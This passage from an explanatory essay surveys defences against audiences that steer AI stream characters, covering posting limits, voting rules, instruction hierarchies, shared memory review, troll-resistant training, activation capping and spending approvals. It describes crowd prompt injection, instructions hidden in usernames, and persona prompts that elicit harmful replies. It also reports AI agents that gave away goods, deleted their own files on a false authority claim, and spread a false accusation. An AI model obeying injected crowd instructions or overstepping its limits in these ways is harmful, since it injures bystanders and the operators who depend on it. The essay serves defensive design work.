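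People's judgments of responsibility seem to follow criticality to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgments better than simple removal did. The experiments are evidence of how people assign responsibility, which may not be how they should assign it.

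The shares also depend on which causes the investigator includes. Suppose the insult needed two of the three messages and also needed the operator to have left the stream unattended. If the investigator counts the operator's decision as a fourth cause, its Shapley value is one half and each message's falls to one sixth. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the operator's decision 1 and still gives each message one half. An investigator who considers only the chat would miss the operator's part. A court might not divide the loss at all, since Anna could demand the full €20,000 from any one of the 40 viewers who planned the accusation.

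### Privacy and the duty to report

A complete log of a stream also records what thousands of people said, some of them children. EU data protection law requires operators to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and people can often ask them to delete it.

Operators can reduce the risk by removing private details early. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for replaying agents' recorded sessions, redacts sensitive values before it writes any record and keeps the structure that its tests rely on. For a chat, the operator could replace each username with a code and store the key separately. But the model usually sees the usernames, and a viewer can put an instruction in one, so redacting them can change the result of a replay. The operator may have to keep the unredacted context for a short time, with strict limits on who can open it.

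How long to keep records depends on how long a message can do harm. A month might be enough for ordinary chat if the operator keeps the relevant part longer after a complaint. A record of who caused a memory note should last as long as the note does. Otherwise, a character could repeat a false accusation a year later and nobody could find out where it came from.

Few of the operators in these cases have to report what their logs show. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. Neither law covers small operators such as a streamer who rents a model.

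The duty to report depends on the kind of incident as well as the size of the company. California's definition centres on catastrophic risks and on deaths or injuries, for instance after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. A slur, a false accusation or an emptied vending machine is far too minor to count. In Anna's case, the laws might cover the developer, but it would have nothing to report. The streamer, who holds the context and the memory records, could delete them the next morning without breaking either law, though a court might hold the deletion against the streamer if Anna had already complained.

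## Which defences work against coordinated steering?

Good logs might have helped Anna identify the 40 viewers who got a character to call her a thief, but only after she had lost her job. The operator could have stopped them at several earlier points. Their messages had to reach the chat, be selected and override the operator's instructions. The false claim then had to get past any filter on the character's speech and any check on what the software saves to memory.

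If five defences each stop half of a group's attempts and fail independently, only about 3 percent of attempts succeed. Real defences seldom fail independently. For example, wording that gets past a model may also get past a filter built on the same model. An imperfect defence is still worth having if it works differently from the others, so a simple limit on posting can help even a well-trained model.

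### Limits on who can post

Twitch lets channel owners make viewers wait between messages, restrict the chat to accounts that have followed the channel for a set time, and require a verified phone number.

A wait between messages removes the advantage of posting often. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 viewers wrote 9.3 percent of the messages because they posted five times as often as everyone else. If everyone posts once, the group writes 2 percent. The wait doesn't affect occasional viewers, but it spoils the chat for regulars who come to talk to each other. An operator can avoid this by letting people chat freely and counting only one message from each person when the software selects what the model will see.

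A limit on each account works only if each person has only one account. If the 200 members had five accounts each, they would be back at 9.3 percent. Phone checks make extra accounts more expensive, but they exclude people who have no number of their own or don't want to share it. The platform can do more than a streamer because it sees how accounts behave across many channels, while the streamer sees little besides usernames.

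A minimum account age keeps out people who create accounts for a raid, and a minimum following time keeps out those who arrive from a link that evening, as some of the people who attacked Tay did. Either rule also shuts out genuine newcomers, and a following time is useless on a new channel, where everyone is a newcomer. It makes sense to apply these rules only when something unusual happens, such as newcomers sending 40 percent of the messages instead of the usual 5. Neither rule would help against a channel's own regulars, or against the journalists who emptied their newsroom's vending machine.

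### Selection and voting

With one message per person, the chance that a random draw of 20 messages includes at least one from the group is

P(at least one from the group) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 0.33

The limit cuts the number of answers the group gets from nearly two out of 20 to 0.4, on average. Without the limit, the software had an 86 percent chance of picking the group at least once in 20 answers. With the limit, that chance still reaches 70 percent after 60 answers, so the limit slows the group down but doesn't keep it out.

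Operators can also limit how many answers one person gets. A limit of ten a day would have hindered the reporter whose exchange of more than 140 messages led to the newsroom's first giveaway, but it would also frustrate customers with complicated complaints.

Operators should also limit how many paid messages any one person can buy. If an operator reserves two of every 20 answers for people who pay, a group that buys both would get about as many answers as it got by flooding the chat. A limit would reduce the operator's income, so a streamer might hesitate to set one.

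A small group has a harder time swinging a vote when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. If all 10,000 viewers vote on whether the character should do something, the group of 200 needs 4,801 of the other 9,800 votes to win by a simple majority, or 49 percent. If the proposal needs 60 percent of all votes, the group needs 5,800 of those 9,800, or 59 percent. When the other viewers vote at random, the group nearly always wins under the first rule and practically never under the second. But a harmless idea with 55 percent support also fails under the second rule.

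A runoff works better when viewers can suggest anything. In the earlier example, 9,800 viewers split evenly among 50 suggestions, so the group won with 200 votes against 196 for each rival. A second vote between the top two would let viewers whose suggestions had been eliminated choose between them. Even if only 500 of them took part and 400 opposed the group, it would lose by 596 votes to 300. The second round might take 30 seconds, which is tolerable for choosing a song but too slow for steering a character in a game.

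An operator could instead require each suggestion to have 5 percent support. That would stop the group, but in this example it would also stop all 50 other suggestions.

### Ranking the operator's instructions above the chat

Once a viewer's message is in the context, its effect depends largely on how the developer trained the model. Many developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI puts its own instructions first, followed by the operator's, the user's and finally any text that a tool returns. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones. If the operator forbids accusations against real people and a viewer asks for a song about Anna stealing money, the character can sing about something else.

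These rankings worked badly until recently. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models tasks with two contradictory formatting rules, such as a minimum of ten sentences in the system prompt and a maximum of four in the user's message. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the rules conflicted, the worst model followed the higher-ranked one 9.6 percent of the time on average, and the best did so 45.8 percent of the time.

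Training can make a model much better at following higher-ranked instructions when users try to make it break them. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had one model repeatedly write messages meant to make another, GPT-5-Mini, break a higher-ranked instruction. A short program checked each reply, and the training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the instruction. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that refusing everything wouldn't earn a high reward.

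Across 16 tests, the model's average success at following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attempts to its answers, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The model's scores in science and mathematics held up, but it became slightly less pleasant to talk to, which may matter more to an entertainer than to a bank. Its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

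A defence that works 94.1 percent of the time is still too weak to rely on against a persistent crowd. If a group gets 20 answers and each attempt has a 5.9 percent chance of working, it has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With the untrained model, the chance would be 97 percent. The limit on posting also helps. At three answers a minute, a group that writes 9.3 percent of the messages gets its 20 answers in about 72 minutes on average, while one that writes 2 percent needs five and a half hours, by which time the stream may be over.

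Crowds may also have an advantage that tests with a single attacker miss. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) describes models that often ignore the rule that the system prompt outranks the user, but strongly obey social cues such as authority or consensus. A chat in which 200 people demand the same thing looks like consensus, even if the other 9,800 viewers disagree. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still calls the boundary between operator and user brittle, because a model can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

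Operators can reduce the problem by having ordinary software count votes and give the model only the result. Such a tally would have protected Anthropic's shopkeeping agent from an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted.

### Viewers who want different things

An instruction hierarchy doesn't settle disputes between viewers, because they all have the same rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five levels: the platform's rules, the operator's system prompt, each user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. Every viewer's chat message falls on the fourth level.

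The usual conversation format makes this worse because it has only one user role. Software that serves several people typically puts all their messages into that role, labelled with their names. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models handle this, using simulated office workers. In one test, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks the model to continue it.

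Conflicts made nearly all the models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent, and GLM-5.3, the model with the best overall average, fell from 94.2 to 91.2. In another test, models had to protect confidential information while some users claimed permissions they didn't have. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test would have made it look safer than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol's privacy score stayed at 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people entitled to the information.

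Developers have since released stronger models, and the test had clear ranks and rules that a public chat lacks. A stream has only a few obvious ranks, such as operator, moderator and viewer. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model and recording where each instruction came from. On a stream, the software could verify that a message came from the operator's account before labelling it as the operator's. The model would then not have to judge whether someone claiming to be the operator is telling the truth. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent got that judgment wrong and deleted its own files.

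### Memory

The safest memory design keeps a separate store for each viewer and puts a viewer's notes in the context only when the character answers that viewer. If each of the 40 viewers who lied about Anna had written only to their own store, a newcomer's question about her charity wouldn't have brought the lie back into the context.

Separate memory stores for each viewer protect less on a public stream than in a private assistant, because everyone hears the answer. If the software chose one of the 40 viewers to answer the following week, it could retrieve that viewer's note, and the character could repeat the lie to the whole audience. Separate stores would also limit running jokes, since Neuro-sama would call Vedal "mosquito" only when answering viewers who had already used the nickname.

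A compromise is to add a shared store and have a person review each note before it goes in. If the software produces 20 notes an evening and each takes 15 seconds to check, the review takes five minutes. A moderator would probably approve the nickname and reject an accusation of theft. The joke would arrive a day late, which seems a minor drawback.

Small channels can automate part of the review. The software might reject any note that makes a factual claim about a real person, or accept a note only after different viewers have supported it on several days. Neither rule is perfect, but the second would stop a false story from entering shared memory on the night of a raid. Yang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Rezazadeh and colleagues that gave agents a shared memory with permissions that could change over time. Such permissions control who can use a note, but someone still has to check whether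 it is true.

### Learning from helpers and trolls

Training on user feedback needs stronger protection than a chat does. Hillel and colleagues found that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and ratings, could cause lasting changes to a model that everyone uses.

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied an early version of the problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time in the main experiment. Each user supplied about ten messages, and the training set had only 200.

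The best method used the users' labels to check one another:

1. Divide the data into several parts, and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Use that model to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every message has a prediction.
3. Remove everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. Remove any other message whose label disagrees with its prediction, then train the final classifier on what is left.

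The table gives the final classifier's error rate, and guessing would give 50 percent. In the last column, the trolls supplied only messages that were hard to recognise as abusive and labelled them all safe.

| | Everyone honest | Half ordinary trolls | Half trolls who call abuse safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removing suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removing suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
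| Removing both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both kinds of suspicious data worked well against ordinary trolls because people who gave one bad label usually gave others. Removing whole users was too severe on its own because it also discarded the correct labels that part-time trolls gave. The combined method recovered most of the possible improvement, but nearly half of the messages it discarded didn't need removing. It also raised the error rate from 4 to 5 percent when everyone was honest.

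The last column is the most worrying for an audience-steered character. None of the methods beat ordinary training against trolls who called abuse safe, and most made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to a lack of correctly labelled examples of the same kind of abuse. A chat that applauds whenever a character is cruel would send a similar signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows this kind of signal in a real conversation, where a user responded positively after getting a model past its restrictions.

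Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Scoring each message partly by its author's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring each one alone. This method needs several messages from each person, so a channel that accepts only one message per viewer has less data to use unless it compares behaviour across many evenings.

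*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to give a mathematical guarantee of how well a system that keeps learning can withstand someone who adapts to it. One of its experiments concerns the reward used to train chatbots. It uses a simple reward model that scores a reply as θᵀx, where x is a list of numbers describing the prompt and reply, and θ is a list of weights learned from people's ratings. A guarantee for a model this simple doesn't automatically apply to a commercial chatbot.

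In the meantime, developers can limit how much any one person's ratings count. This follows the same principle as limiting each viewer to one message, and it resembles the privacy methods Solanki and colleagues tested. Adding more honest ratings would probably help less, judging by Hillel and colleagues' results.

### Keeping the character stable

Developers can also act on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues published work with Anthropic on persona vectors, which represent traits as directions in those activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers compute a trait's vector by averaging the activations from replies that show the trait, doing the same for replies that don't, and subtracting one average from the other.

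A developer can use the vector for cruelty to monitor a model or to change its behaviour. If the model's activations move steadily towards cruelty over an evening, the software could alert a moderator before anyone hears a slur. Subtracting some of the vector while the model writes should make its replies less cruel without retraining. An operator would have to test whether this also makes a character less sarcastic.

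Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured a related defence. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and pirates, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that a chatbot plays by default. The assistant axis is the direction from the average role to that default.

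Their method, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. At selected layers of the network, it changes the activations h according to

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h lie along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 10 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the value to 10. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 12, the formula leaves h unchanged.

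Lu and colleagues tested capping on two of the models, using prompts that told them to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Such prompts had worked 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent and didn't lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a model that had given harmful replies to 80 percent of the prompts would still give them to about a third.

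The method has a drawback for entertainers because it pulls every character towards a polite consultant. The roles and traits least like the assistant included comedian, fool, flippant and irreverent, which are roughly what an AI streamer needs. An operator would need a range built around the intended persona, perhaps one that allowed sarcasm but limited cruelty. Lu and colleagues didn't test such a range, or test the method against a crowd. A streamer who rents a closed model would also need the developer's help, because the method requires access to the model's activations.

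They also found that, in conversations with simulated users, a model's position on the axis depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. Practical questions kept the model close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. If this holds for streams, a moderator could steady a drifting character by giving it a few practical questions.

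Newer tools are designed to translate activations into plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards a close match, which encourages informative descriptions but doesn't directly reward accurate ones. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) similarly notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

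### Filters and approval of costly acts

A filter on the character's replies can catch a bad reply whether or not viewers steered the model into it. Its main drawback is that it also blocks harmless replies. Suppose a character gives 30,240 replies a week, about three of which contain slurs. A filter that catches nine slurs in ten but wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else will block about 302 harmless replies a week, or roughly 110 for each slur it stops. That is a reasonable trade on a comedy stream, since each wrongly blocked reply removes about 20 seconds of talk. A short delay before each reply airs gives moderators time to catch some of what the filter misses.

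The operator must also decide what happens when the filter breaks. The makers of *Nothing, Forever* believed their moderation tool was working when it wasn't. If their software had required the tool's approval before each line, the disconnected tool would have left the show silent instead of letting a transphobic routine air.

Agents that spend money need firm limits in the software that carries out their orders. If the newsroom's vending agent had needed a person's approval to spend more than $20, the journalists could still have persuaded it to order a PlayStation, but the purchase would not have gone through without that approval. A minimum price in the payment software would have prevented the free snacks. These limits work whatever the crowd says, because the software that enforces them takes no input from the chat. Yang and colleagues describe CaMeL, a 2025 system that applies the same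 idea by checking permissions and the flow of information outside the model.

A spending limit also makes the worst case easy to calculate. With a limit of $50 a day and an owner who checks the account every morning, a crowd can waste at most $50 before the owner notices. Requiring approval takes longer and annoys honest customers, so it is best kept for purchases, messages to strangers and other acts that are hard to undo. The person approving them must also be able to refuse. In the vending trials, a second agent running on the same model was a poor substitute for that person.

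### How much steering to allow

If an operator applied the strictest version of every defence, the show would be very safe, but few people would want to watch it. Newcomers would have to wait a week to type, nothing they said would enter the character's memory, and the character would sound dry and professional. Fans of Neuro-sama give money partly because they can change what happens on stream.

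Matching the defence to the possible harm makes more sense. Viewers can choose songs, games and nicknames under loose rules, because a bad choice is over in a few minutes. Payments, shared memories and claims about real people need strict rules. Organised viewers could then still badger the character into singing, which is harmless, but the same level of organisation wouldn't be enough to make it accuse Anna.

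The only complete defence is to stop taking input from the audience, as Sage did when it closed the AI Village chat to viewers. That shut out the viewers who invented market news, but also the one who had worked out why an agent's shop wouldn't open.
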